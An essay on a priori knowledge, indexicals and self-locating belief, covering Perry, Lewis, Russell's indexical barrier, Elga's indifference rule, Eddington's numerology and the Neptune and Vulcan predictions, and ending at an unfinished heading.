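The guarantee has exceptions. Someone can record "I am not here now" on an answering machine, and callers will usually take it as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists half a dozen discussions of such cases. Kaplan considered only situations in which the speaker is at the relevant place at the relevant time, and Ruffino notes that philosophers dispute this restriction.

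Chalmers shows that whether "I am here now" is deeply contingent depends on how deep contingency is defined. On one definition, considering a world as actual affects only sentences that contain "actually", openly or in disguise. "I am here now" does not contain that word, so it would be deeply contingent and still a priori. Chalmers prefers a broader definition, on which each world comes with a marked individual and a marked time, so that "I" and "now" have something to refer to. The sentence is then true in every marked world in which the individual has a location, and, with that condition added, it is deeply necessary. On either definition, the heiress cannot work out where she is from the sentence.

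### A believer and an explainer

Timothy Williamson proposed "there is at least one believer" as a contingent a priori truth that contains no names and no words such as "I" or "actually". The reasoning, as Ruffino sets it out, uses an unusual rule that you may believe P if "someone believes that P" entails P. Following this rule never produces a false belief, because anyone who follows it believes P, and that entails P. The rule applies here because "someone believes that there is at least one believer" entails that there is at least one believer.

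This truth seems deeply contingent, because there might have been no believers at all and nothing in the meaning of the sentence rules that out. Some people hold that God exists necessarily, which would make it necessary that there is a believer. For them, Williamson changed the example to "There is at least one *fallible* believer". An infallible being who believes this must be right, and a fallible being who believes it is itself an example. The rule gives a reasoner a fact about the world, but only one that its own believing is enough to make true.

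John Hawthorne argued in 2002 for a much more substantial case, which Turri describes. The Explainer is a being without a body that has not yet had any sensory experience. It considers the courses of experience it might have once it gets a body, and works out which theory of physics would best explain each. It concludes that theory T would best explain a certain life history, L, and infers "If I undergo L, then T is true". This conditional is contingent, because the best explanation of a set of experiences can be false. Hawthorne finds it plausible that if the conditional is true, the Explainer knows it through thought alone.

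Avnur (2011) replied to Hawthorne in the journal that had published the argument. Turri objects that the best explanation may still be improbable. If T explains L in 40% of the worlds where L occurs, and no rival theory explains it in more than 20%, T is the best explanation, but something else explains L in most of those worlds. So if the Explainer's conditional is true, the Explainer is lucky, like a driver who happens to look at the only real barn in a county full of barn fronts. Turri admits that some philosophers would still call the Explainer's belief knowledge if T explained L in all the worlds most like the Explainer's own. He also doubts that a bodiless being can show us anything about what humans can know.

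Even if Hawthorne is right, the Explainer gets its conditional by inference to the best explanation, not by deduction. A machine that only deduces could not take this step, though someone could add the conditional to its premises.

### The most unlikely event

Turri also holds that people can know contingent truths a priori, even ones that they recognise as contingent. His argument has four premises and two conclusions:

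1. If you have a true belief that Q, and your justification for it is not accidental, then you know that Q. (Premise)
2. If you know that Q, and your justification is a priori, then you know that Q a priori. (Premise)
3. So if you have a true belief that Q whose justification is a priori and not accidental, you know that Q a priori. (From 1 and 2)
4. If your justified belief rests only on an intuition, then its justification is a priori. (Premise)
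5. You can have a non-accidental justification for believing a contingent proposition that rests only on an intuition. (Premise)
6. So you can have contingent a priori knowledge. (From 3, 4 and 5)

Here, you have an intuition when a proposition seems true to you just because you understand it. Turri expects his opponents to accept steps 2 and 4, so the argument depends mostly on step 5, which he supports with an example. Sam wonders whether the most unlikely possible event is happening right now, meaning whichever event was, an instant ago, the least likely to happen at the present instant. It seems to her that the event is not happening, though it could be. She believes this, and she is right. She has not looked at anything, and Turri doubts that looking could even strengthen her reason for believing it.

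Turri revises the example to meet three objections. The first is that there may be no least likely event, because the chance that two independent, uncertain events both happen is lower than the chance of each one. Turri therefore excludes combinations of events. The second is that several events might tie for least likely, and it might be quite likely that one of them is happening, so Sam adds the condition that there is a unique least likely event. The third is that the least likely event might not be unlikely. If an electron has a 49% chance of going left and a 51% chance of going right, and everything else about the next instant is settled, the least likely event is that it goes left. Sam's final belief is that if there is a unique least likely possible event, and its chance is at most one in a quintillion (10¹⁸), then it is not happening.

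The remaining objections are that even such long odds are not enough for knowledge. Some philosophers hold that we should assert only what we know, and that Sam should say only that the event is almost certainly not happening. Turri thinks it is entirely appropriate for Sam to say simply that it is not happening. Others hold that purely statistical grounds never give knowledge, which would explain why we are reluctant to say that someone knows, before she hears the result, that her lottery ticket has lost. Turri replies that people do tell lottery players "You know you are wasting your money". He adds an example from Keith DeRose, in which someone learns from a newspaper that the Bulls beat the Knicks 87–83, although newspapers very occasionally print scores the wrong way round.

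The newspaper example gives Turri less support than he needs. If the Bulls had lost, the paper would very probably have printed a different score, but if the most unlikely event were happening, Sam would still believe that it wasn't. Her method would also fail if she used it often enough. If she formed a new belief like this at each of a quintillion instants, and each event independently had a chance of exactly one in a quintillion, the probability that at least one of her beliefs was false would be about 63%.

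In any case, a machine that only deduces could not reach Sam's belief. It could deduce from her description that the event has a chance of at most one in a quintillion, but not that the event isn't happening. Sam also learns very little from her belief, because she does not know which event she has ruled out. Turri suggests that the event might be the most massive object in the universe quantum tunnelling through a barrier. To know that this specific event was not happening, she would need to have learned some physics from observation.

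### What a running system could know

A programmer could give a computer a rule that lets it write "I am running now" at any time. If "I" refers to the system that writes the sentence and "now" to the time of writing, the sentence is true every time. It is also contingent, because the power could have failed. The system does not have to check anything first, just as someone who follows Williamson's rule does not have to look for believers. If it relied instead on noticing its own activity, many philosophers would count that as a kind of experience. As Turri notes, philosophers disagree about whether even "I exist" is an empirical belief. As with the answering machine, the sentence is not guaranteed to be true for someone who reads a printout after the computer has been switched off and takes "now" to mean the time of reading.

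The system could go further by introducing names the way Evans introduced "Julius". It could stipulate that "Host" refers to whatever machine it is running on, "Zero" to the present moment, and "Client" to whoever it is working for. It could then write "I am running on Host at Zero, and if I am working for exactly one person, that person is Client". This looks like an answer to where the system is running, when, and for whom.

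But a copy of the system on another continent a year later could make the same stipulations and write the same sentence, which would again be true. To find out the date of Zero, the system needs a clock, or a premise that someone got from one. To find out which machine Host is, it needs something like a serial number, and to find out who Client is, a name or an account record. Even a complete history of the world would not be enough if it avoided words such as "I" and "now", because it would describe both copies without indicating which one was reading it.

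## Two gods who know every fact except which god they are

In 1977 the philosopher John Perry imagined a reader in this position. Rudolf Lingens has amnesia and is lost in the main library at Stanford University. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed description of the library. Perry held that however much Lingens reads, he will not know who or where he is until he is ready to say that he is Rudolf Lingens and that this place is aisle five on floor six.

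David Lewis discussed the example two years later in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Every book Lingens reads rules out some of the worlds he might be living in, but it does not tell him where he is in his own world. The books are like a map with no dot showing where the map is. Such a map can be accurate, but nobody can find out where they are from the map alone.

Lingens can still solve his problem, because he can see. Suppose he concludes from the books that exactly one person is looking at shelves like the ones in front of him, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five. He can then deduce that he is Lingens. But one of his premises is "I am looking at shelves like these", and he got it by looking around, not by reading.

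Lewis imagined two gods, one who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and another who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. They know exactly which possible world they live in, so they know every proposition that is true there, including that the god on the tallest mountain throws manna. Yet neither knows which mountain he lives on. Lewis suggested that they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they were seeing it from.

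If one of the gods found out that he lived on the tallest mountain, he would know more than before. But he would not have learned another proposition, because he already knew every true one. Lewis took a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, and no set of worlds can distinguish two gods who live in the same world. He concluded that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. A god who believes that he lives on the tallest mountain ascribes to himself the property of living there, which only one of them has. Someone with an ordinary belief, such as that a certain glue dissolves in acetone, ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does.

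Some philosophers would say that the gods do lack knowledge of a proposition. They hold that there is another possible world exactly like the gods' own except that the gods have swapped places, and that a god who does not know which mountain he is on does not know which of these worlds he lives in. Lewis replied that even if we suppose the god knows which world is his, that world contains both mountains, and he could be on either for all he knows. He knows the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain", but he does not know that those words would express it, because that depends on which god he is.

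Lewis gave a similar example about time. An insomniac knows that he lies awake all through the night of 13–14 February 1978, wondering what time it is. At 3:49 he may know everything that happens that night and still not know that it is 3:49.

### Contexts and context shifts

Lewis's argument depends on our agreeing that the gods' predicament is possible. Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, proves a related result about sentences with indexicals, which are words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. In her version of the story, each god knows which sentences without indexicals are true, and the question is whether either can deduce a sentence such as "I am the angry god". Her proof uses four definitions.

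- A context consists of an agent, a place, a time and a world, written ⟨a, p, t, w⟩. "I" refers to the agent and "here" to the place.
- A model specifies which individuals, places, times and worlds there are, what each name refers to, what each predicate applies to at each time in each world, and one context. Premises entail a conclusion if it is true in every model in which they are all true.
- One model is a context shift of another if the two are alike except, perhaps, for the agent and the place.
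- A sentence is indexical if it is true in some model and false in a context shift of that model. Likewise, a set of sentences is indexical if all its members are true in some model but not in some context shift of it.

The limited indexical barrier theorem is then as follows. If Γ is a non-indexical set of sentences and φ is an indexical sentence, Γ does not entail φ, unless φ is true in every context shift of every model in which Γ is true. The proof is short:

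1. Suppose that the exception does not apply. Then there is a model M in which Γ is true, and a context shift N of M in which φ is false.
2. Since Γ is non-indexical, a context shift cannot make it false. So Γ is true in N as well.
3. In N, the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. So Γ does not entail φ.

Let M be a model of the gods' world in which the agent is the god on the tallest mountain, so "I live on the tallest mountain" is true in M. If we change only which god is the agent, everything the gods know is still true, but "I live on the tallest mountain" is false. That sentence therefore does not follow from what they know.

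These definitions do not depend on which words a sentence contains. "I am here now" contains three indexicals, but it is true in every model of Russell's logic, so no context shift can make it false. It therefore counts as non-indexical, and the theorem does not rule out deducing it.

The exception covers cases like this one. Both gods know that all gods live on mountains, so each can deduce "If I am a god, I live on a mountain". The premise is non-indexical, but the conclusion is indexical because, in a model where one god lives on a mountain and another in a valley, it is true if the first is the agent and false if the second is. The premise is false in that model, though, and in every model where the premise is true, the conclusion is true whoever the agent is.

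Non-indexical premises don't entail an indexical conclusion unless they also entail its generalisation, which replaces "I" with "every individual" and "here" with "every place". So the gods can deduce about themselves only what they can deduce about everyone. Russell published an earlier version of the theorem in *Indexicals, context-sensitivity and the failure of implication* (2011). *A Farewell to Fragility*, Lloyd Humberstone's long critical notice of her 2023 book on the subject, explains how she first arrived at the exception.

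The 2011 paper also proves a barrier in the other direction, from indexical premises to non-indexical conclusions, again with exceptions. A system that can always write "I am running now" can deduce that something is running, but it needs another premise, such as "I am copy A", to deduce that copy A is running.

### "Now" and dated sentences

Russell's context shifts change the agent and the place but not the time, because many sentences without indexicals, such as "It is raining", are true at some times and false at others. In her logic, "It is raining" entails "It is raining now". If shifts could change the time, "It is raining" would count as indexical, although it seems to be an ordinary statement about the weather.

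Place works differently in her logic, because "It is raining" can be true when it is raining in Chicago but not here. Humberstone doubts that the difference is that deep. English speakers use "here" and "now" in much the same way, and a language could have verb forms that mark how far away an event is, just as tenses mark when it happens.

We can avoid the problem by giving every premise a date. "It rains in Glasgow at noon on 3 March 2026", read without tense, is true at all times or at none. One model is a time shift of another if the two differ at most in the time in the context. A time shift cannot make a dated sentence false, but it can make "It is now noon on 3 March 2026" false. The proof then works as before, with time shifts in place of context shifts. Dated premises entail a sentence that a time shift can make false only if that sentence is true in every time shift of every model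 in which the premises are true.

Suppose the insomniac has a complete minute-by-minute record of his night. The record is true at both 3:49 and 3:50, but "It is now 3:49" is true only at 3:49, so he cannot deduce it from the record. If the record implies that the front door is locked at every moment of history, he can deduce that it is locked now. If the door is locked only for that one night, he also needs the premise that it is now that night.

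Likewise, the machine in the sealed room could not have derived its premise "Today is Tuesday" from any number of dated weather records, even records of future weather.

### Two copies with the same log

Suppose a company runs two copies of a program and gives both the same complete log. According to the log, there are exactly two copies, A and B. Copy A serves customers and is not in a test, while copy B is in a test and does not serve customers. The log refers to the copies only by name and gives a date for every event. The copies have no other input, and one of them tries to deduce "I serve customers".

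| Sentence | Agent is copy A | Agent is copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A serves customers | True | True |
| If I am copy A, I serve customers | True | True |
| I am copy A or copy B | True | True |
| I serve customers | True | False |
| I am in a test | False | True |

Everything in the log is true in both columns. "I serve customers" is false in the right-hand column, so it does not follow from the log, and copy A cannot deduce it even though it is true of copy A. "I am in a test" is false in the left-hand column, so copy B cannot deduce that either. More computing power would not help, because neither statement can be validly proved from the log.

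"If I am copy A, I serve customers" follows from the log, but "I am copy A or copy B" does not, because the log also mentions things that are not copies, such as customers, and a context shift can make one of them the agent. The company can still safely give both copies the second sentence as a premise, because it is true for both. Each copy can then deduce that it is either serving customers or in a test, but not which.

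If the log instead contains the sentence "Every copy is in a test", each copy can deduce "If I am a copy, I am in a test". With the additional premise "I am a copy", it can conclude "I am in a test". Copy A and copy B reach this conclusion in the same way, and both are right.

If the company added "I am copy A" to the log, the sentence would be true for one copy and false for the other. To give both a true premise, the company would have to find out which machine was running which copy and give each a different sentence. A copy could also work out its identity from a customer's question if the log recorded that only copy A received that question, but the question would then be an observation, like the shelves that Lingens sees.

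### Other barriers

Russell's proof assumes very little about contexts. It still works if we replace context shifts with any relation between models, as long as the relation never leads from a model in which the premises are true to one in which they are false. She uses this general theorem to derive four more barriers.

Particular sentences don't entail universal ones because adding objects to a model can make a universal sentence false while the particular sentences stay true. Charles Pigden's *Barriers to Entailment* (2025), a review of Russell's book of the same name, illustrates this barrier with the Cambridge spies, a group of British agents who worked for the Soviet Union. "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" remains true however many other spies we add, but "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" becomes false when we add Anthony Blunt, who stayed in Britain.

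For the barrier from past to future, Russell replaces the actual future with another possible one and keeps the past and present the same. A forecast may then become false, even though the records of past rainfall remain true. This barrier also has exceptions. If it is raining now, it follows that at some future time it will be true to say that it rained. Arthur Prior, the founder of modern tense logic, used an example of this kind against Hume.

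The barrier from "is" to "must" holds because adding possible worlds can make it false that something must be so without changing how things are. The last barrier is Hume's law, the principle that premises about what is the case do not entail conclusions about what ought to be. Russell proves it by changing which possible worlds count as morally ideal.

The barriers to universal and future conclusions limit empirical knowledge directly. Laws of nature are universal and forecasts are about the future, so neither follows from a list of particular past observations. These two barriers make part of Hume's argument about induction precise. The indexical barrier also limits empirical knowledge, because people ordinarily find out where they are and what time it is by observation. The barrier from "is" to "must" limits what a reasoner can learn about necessity, not about how the world happens to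 be, and Hume's law concerns values.

These limits can combine. "Copy A is in a test" and "Copy B is in a test" do not entail "Every copy is in a test", because there might be a third copy. The conclusion follows only if the log also contains a universal sentence, such as "There are no other copies". Someone would have had to check the company's machines, or rely on a general rule about them, to know that this sentence was true.

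### Objections to the barrier

Pigden explains the indexical barrier with a suspect who knows that the suspect will be arrested but cannot deduce "I will be arrested" without knowing that he is the suspect. Prior's 1960 objection to Hume's law can be raised against all the barriers. Applied to the copies, it starts with the valid inference from "Copy A serves customers" to "Copy A serves customers or I am in a test". If the longer sentence is indexical, this inference crosses the barrier. If it is not, we can combine it with "Copy A does not serve customers" to deduce "I am in a test", and this second inference crosses the barrier.

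Russell classifies the longer sentence as indexical. This makes the original inference one of the exceptions, because "Copy A serves customers" makes the longer sentence true whoever the agent is. The deduction of "I am in a test" has an indexical premise, so it does not cross the barrier. Pigden thinks Russell has dealt with Prior's examples triumphantly. He says he has criticisms of her book but is keeping them until more philosophers have read it.

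Humberstone is more critical. He points out that the proof never uses the assumption that φ is indexical, so the theorem would be true without it. Russell includes the assumption because only indexical conclusions are at risk. She compares this to telling visitors to check a train's destination only where the trains go to different places.

A more serious worry is that the exception might make the theorem trivial, reducing it to the claim that the premises do not entail the conclusion unless they do. Russell replies that her exception is stricter, because φ must also be true in all the context shifts. But if non-indexical premises are true in a model, they are also true in every context shift of it, and each shift is itself a model. The stricter condition therefore holds exactly when the inference is valid. The theorem is still a useful test, because a single context shift that makes the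 conclusion false shows that nobody can deduce it.

Humberstone adds that the general theorem also allows a barrier between universal premises and existential conclusions, which nobody accepts. "Everything is made of matter" entails "Something is made of matter", but under the theorem this counts as an exception. He therefore raises the possibility that the exception is a "gaping hole" rather than a way to handle a few awkward cases, though he leaves open whether this objection succeeds. The objection matters more for Hume's law, where people disagree about which inferences are valid, than for the two copies, where the table shows directly that the inference fails.

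Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that indexicals are special. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) they argue that examples like Perry's are cases of a more general puzzle that goes back to Frege. Someone can know that Superman flies without knowing that Clark Kent flies, even though they are the same person. Similarly, Lingens knows where Lingens is without knowing where he himself is.

In *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, Torre and Weber reply to this kind of view by arguing that objective information alone can solve Frege's puzzle but not the puzzle about oneself. A reader who finds "Clark Kent is Superman" in an encyclopedia has what she needs to solve Frege's puzzle, but the gods already know everything in every encyclopedia and still don't know which god they are. Torre and Weber also argue that anyone can think of Superman as Clark Kent, whereas no one can share another person's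 way of thinking of himself or herself as "I".

The result about the copies holds whichever side is right. If "I" works like any other name and does not appear in the log, then the argument about the word "apple" applies to it. Whatever the log entails about "I" must be true whichever individual "I" names, so the copies can still deduce about themselves only what they can deduce about everything. Treating "I" as an ordinary name does not explain why "I am here now" is true whenever someone says it, but the argument about the copies does not depend on that explanation.

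### Elga's indifference rule

Neither copy can deduce which one it is, but each might still assign probabilities to the two possibilities. Adam Elga proposes a rule for doing so in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. He defines a centred world as a possible world together with a designated individual and time. Two centred worlds are similar if they involve the same possible world and the designated individuals cannot tell their situations apart from the inside. His rule is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief.

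In one of Elga's examples, O'Leary is locked in the boot of his car and knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00. By 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. Each time he wakes, he should be 50% confident that it is 1:00. In another example, Dr Evil is on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him in a replica of his base and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be only 50% confident that he is Dr Evil, and should surrender.

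If the two copies of the program are in indistinguishable situations, each should have a credence of one half in "I serve customers". If the log lists one copy serving customers and 999 in tests, all indistinguishable, that credence falls to 0.1%. Elga is uneasy that, by the same reasoning, Dr Evil could protect himself by filling his base with brains in vats whose experiences match his own and which will suffer if they surrender. His enemies could respond by making more brains with the opposite incentive, and the fate of the Earth would depend on who made more.

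The rule does not apply between different possible worlds. Elga thinks it would be absurd to require equal credence in the ordinary world and in a world where one is a brain in a vat.

He supports the rule with an argument about Al, who falls asleep knowing that researchers will toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and will duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate then wake in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences when he wakes:

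1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, should be 10%.
3. His credence in heads, given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, should be 10%.

Let a be Al's credence that he is Al. By claims 1 and 2, the toss is independent of who he is. So his credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al is 0.1a, and his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate is 0.9(1 − a). Claim 3 then requires that

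0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1,

which is true only if a = 1/2.

Elga calls claim 3 controversial. To defend it, he imagines that the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing relevant to the toss, and so should still have 10% credence in heads.

*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) argues that this is circular. Al was certain who he was before he slept but no longer is, and he knows that his identity is perfectly correlated with the toss. If *a*, his starting credence that he is Al, is 90%, then 0.1*a* and 0.9(1 − *a*) are both 0.09, and his credence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%. Other starting credences are just as consistent, but his credence in heads stays at 10% only if he already regards the two identities as equally likely, which is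 what Elga wanted to prove.

Elga replied in an email to Azhar and colleagues that claim 3 could be an "undefended premise" if people find it plausible without already accepting the rule. Azhar and colleagues agree that this would remove the circularity, but they do not find claim 3 plausible on its own. They still consider the rule reasonable when Al has no reason to favour either identity.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the rule. He thinks it confuses risk, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability, with uncertainty, where we do not. The coin has a known chance of landing heads, but Al has no comparable basis for judging how likely he is to be the duplicate. Weatherson also considers someone with infinitely many duplicates, each with its own serial number. If she gives every number the same credence, each must get zero,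 and the zeros add up to zero even though she is certain that she has one of the numbers. This second problem arises only with infinitely many duplicates, but the objection about risk applies even when there are two copies.

A copy could be 90% confident of being copy A without contradicting anything in the log, so the log does not entail Elga's rule. A machine that only deduces can use the rule only if someone adds it to the fixed premises. Adding it does not break the indexical barrier, because it is a general rule about all reasoners in such situations. Each copy can apply it to itself, just as each god can apply "All gods live on mountains". Both copies then arrive at the same credence, one half, and they would need different inputs to do better.

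## Facts about nature from calculation: Eddington, Neptune and Vulcan

The two gods could not find out who they were, but they already knew everything else about their world. The English astronomer Arthur Eddington believed that a reasoner could work out much of what they knew without observing anything. He became famous in 1919, when he and Frank Dyson confirmed Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. From 1929 until he died in 1944, he tried to deduce the laws and constants of physics from the way people think and measure.

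In 1936, Eddington imagined an "intelligence, unacquainted with our universe" that knew the system of thought by which human minds interpret their sensations (quoted in Kragh, 2015, *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything*). He wrote that it should be able to work out all the physics that people had learned by experiment. It would deduce general laws, but not particular objects or events. For example, it would infer the existence and properties of radium, but not the size of the Earth.

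### 136 and 137

The fine-structure constant measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. It is a pure number, so it has the same value whatever units people use. Eddington worked with its inverse, hc/2πe², where h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and e is the charge of the electron. In 1929 he announced that this was 136. His count went roughly like this:

1. Paul Dirac's equation for the electron, published a year earlier, uses four-by-four tables of numbers. There are 16 independent tables of this kind.
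2. With two electrons, any of the 16 for the first can go with any of the 16 for the second, which makes 256 combinations.
3. Nobody can tell two electrons apart, so a combination and its mirror image count as one. Sixteen combinations are their own mirror images, and the other 240 form 120 pairs.
4. 16 + 120 = 136, which is 16 × 17 / 2.

Dominoes follow the same rule. Each half of a tile has one of seven values, from blank to six, so a full set has 7 × 8 / 2 = 28 tiles.

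The sealed machine could do this arithmetic from the Peano axioms, but it could not deduce the strength of a force from it, because none of its axioms are about forces. Eddington needed a further premise, that the inverse fine-structure constant equals this count. Ian Durham objects in *Sir Arthur Eddington and the Foundations of Modern Physics* that Eddington treated the constant as a first principle instead of deriving it from first principles, which went against the spirit of his own theory.

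Experiments kept giving about 137. At first Eddington wrote that he could not persuade himself that the fault lay with the theory. Then he added one to his 136, on the grounds that any two particles in the universe can be swapped without anyone being able to tell. According to *Eddington & Uncertainty*, he moved to 137 in 1930, went back to 136 in a 1931 paper, and later returned to 137 for good. He said he had obtained it "by pure deduction", using only hypotheses "already accepted as fundamental in wave mechanics". But physicists had accepted those hypotheses because of experiments, so even by his own account he had empirical premises.

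In 1931 the physicists Guido Beck, Hans Bethe and Wolfgang Riezler published a parody in which they deduced the temperature of absolute zero, −273 °C, from 2 × 137 − 1 = 273. The Celsius scale is based on the freezing and boiling points of water, so the number can't be deduced from a count of electron states.

### The fishing net

Eddington thought such deductions were possible because our senses and concepts select what we can find. In a 1939 book, he illustrated this with a zoologist who studies sea life with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. Anyone who examined the net could have predicted this law about the catch without seeing a fish. Eddington thought the laws of physics were like that. He even held that our senses and concepts determine the number of electrons and protons in the universe, which he put at 2 × 136 × 2²⁵⁶, or about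 3.15 × 10⁷⁹.

The net example supports less than Eddington wanted. Somebody has to examine the net to learn that its mesh is two inches wide, which is a contingent fact, as is the way human minds work. So the intelligence Eddington imagines starts with information about the world, and its premises are fixed only in the wide sense. The net also guarantees only a minimum length for the fish caught, while their number depends on the sea.

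Eddington's supporters could point to some close agreements between his calculations and measurements. Kragh reproduces Eddington's values for several constants beside the measurements of the 1940s, but later measurements match those values less closely.

| Constant | Eddington | Measured in the 1940s | Measured now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse fine-structure constant | 137 | 137.009 | 137.036 |
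| Proton mass divided by electron mass | 1836.34 | 1836.27 | 1836.15 |
| Gravitational constant (10⁻¹¹ N m² kg⁻²) | 6.6665 | 6.670 | 6.674 |
| Hubble constant (km/s per megaparsec) | 572.36 | 560 | about 70 |

*Attempts at a determination of the fine-structure constant from first principles* (2014) gives the modern value as about 137.036, which differs from 137 by more than a million times the experimental uncertainty. The last row, for the Hubble constant, is worse for Eddington. This constant describes how fast distant galaxies recede, and astronomers in his day had overestimated it by a factor of eight. Eddington derived their mistaken figure and took the agreement as evidence for his theory. A sound deduction of the true value would have disagreed with them, so it looks as if he let the measurements guide his choice of steps.

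Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, supported the project enthusiastically in the late 1930s, but in 1940 he admitted that he could not understand an important part of it. Most physicists rejected it. Wolfgang Pauli called the 136 argument "complete nonsense" in a letter of 1929. When Eddington lectured in Poland in 1938, Hendrik Kramers remarked that he seemed to be hearing about another quantum theory, which contradicted the ordinary one in many places. *Oscar Klein and Gauge Theory* says that the younger physicists had chosen Kramers to deal with Eddington. Kramers's objection does more damage than the mismatch with experiment, because if Eddington was not using the accepted quantum mechanics, he also could not rely on the experiments that supported it.

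Dirac was among Eddington's critics, but in 1939 he speculated that in a future physics, a person with complete knowledge of mathematics could deduce every historical event, even the most trivial. Eddington did not go that far, since he thought that the universe keeps producing new contingent facts. Dirac also held that the rules of mathematics do not determine which laws nature follows. If so, his mathematician would still need some observation to learn which mathematical scheme describes our world.

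### Neptune

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier also used calculation to find something new, but he began with observations. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its predicted path by about a thirtieth of a degree. Astronomers had deduced that path from Newton's law of gravitation, the masses of the Sun and the known planets, earlier positions of Uranus, and the assumption that nothing else was pulling on it noticeably. Since the conclusion was false, at least one premise was false, but astronomers could not work out which by logic alone.

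Several explanations had been suggested for Uranus's unexpected motion. *Game of Orbits* (2018) mentions that Newton's law might be inaccurate so far from the Sun, or that a passing comet might have dragged Uranus off course. *Towards Strong AI* (2024) adds errors of observation. Le Verrier recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn and examined the rival explanations. His surviving manuscripts for the project run to about 1,300 pages, according to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017). On 1 June 1846 he told the French Academy of Sciences that the only hypothesis left to try was a body that acted on Uranus continuously and changed its motion slowly.

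To say where this body was, he needed these premises:

- Newton's law holds exactly, as far out as Uranus and beyond.
- The recorded positions of Uranus, some of them from before anyone knew it was a planet, are accurate to within small errors.
- Jupiter and Saturn have the masses that astronomers had assigned to them.
- A single undiscovered planet causes the rest of the deviation.
- That planet orbits in nearly the same plane as the others and about twice as far out as Uranus. Le Verrier took this starting distance from the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets.

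Astronomers normally know where a planet is and calculate its pull on others, but Le Verrier had to work backwards. He wrote equations connecting each discrepancy in the position of Uranus with the unknown planet's mass and orbit, then looked for the values that fitted best. He sent the resulting position to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. On the night of 23 September 1846, Galle called out the stars he saw through the telescope while Heinrich d'Arrest checked them against a map, until they came to one that was not on the map.

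| | Le Verrier's planet | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the Sun on 1 January 1847 | 326.5° | within 1° of this |
| Average distance (Earth's distance = 1) | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Time to orbit the Sun | 217 years | 165 years |
| Mass as a fraction of the Sun's | 1/9,300 | 1/19,400 |

Le Verrier's prediction was accurate only about the planet's direction. The Titius–Bode law fails for Neptune, and his predicted planet was too far away and about twice as heavy as Neptune. These two errors partly cancelled, because a heavier planet farther out would have pulled on Uranus in much the same way. The pull was strongest around 1822, when Uranus passed between the Sun and Neptune, and the timing of that disturbance revealed the direction. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a happy accident. That seems too harsh, since the English astronomer John Couch Adams had independently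 reached a similar position by similar methods. But Peirce was right that some of Le Verrier's premises were false. A valid argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion, and astronomers needed a telescope to confirm that Le Verrier's conclusion about the direction was true.

### Vulcan

In 1859 Le Verrier found a similar problem with Mercury. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so the perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves too. Measured against the stars, it moves about 575 arcseconds a century, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. By Newton's law, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these. Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds, and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb later corrected it to 43.

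Le Verrier again kept Newton's law and proposed unseen matter, this time a planet or a swarm of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then reported seeing a small black disc cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him, believed him, and calculated that the object took just under 20 days to orbit the Sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, especially during eclipses. A few people thought they had seen it, but nobody confirmed a sighting, and there is no such planet.

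Other astronomers modified Newton's law instead. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance r as 1/r^(2 + δ), where δ is 0.00000016. For a nearly circular orbit, this turns the perihelion by about πδ radians, or 0.10 arcseconds, on each circuit. Mercury completes about 415 circuits a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. But Hall had chosen δ to get that result, and his law did not fit the Moon's motion.

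In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated the effect from general relativity, his new theory of gravity. In that theory the perihelion advances on each circuit by

6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²) radians,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, a the planet's average distance, e a measure of how elongated the orbit is, and c the speed of light. For the Sun, GM/c² is about 1.48 km, and for Mercury a(1 − e²) is about 55.5 million km. The result is 0.10 arcseconds per circuit and 43 per century. Einstein had nothing to adjust, because astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons.

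Hall's law and Einstein's theory give the same number for Mercury, so astronomers needed other evidence to choose between them, such as the Moon's orbit and the starlight that Eddington photographed in 1919. Einstein's figure also depends on the premise that the Sun is very nearly round. In 1967 Robert Dicke and Mark Goldenberg reported that the Sun was flattened enough to account for about 3 of the 43 arcseconds under Newton's law, in which case Einstein's figure would no longer have matched the observations. Later observers found the Sun much rounder.

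Le Verrier's reasoning about Mercury was as sound as his reasoning about Uranus. If Newton's law is exact and the astronomers' records are right, something unseen must be pulling on Mercury. But checking every line of both calculations would not have revealed that the Uranus calculation led to a planet and the Mercury calculation did not. The sum rule for uncertain premises would not help either, because it requires an estimate of how doubtful each premise is, which the calculations do not provide.

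### A physics argument in a proof checker

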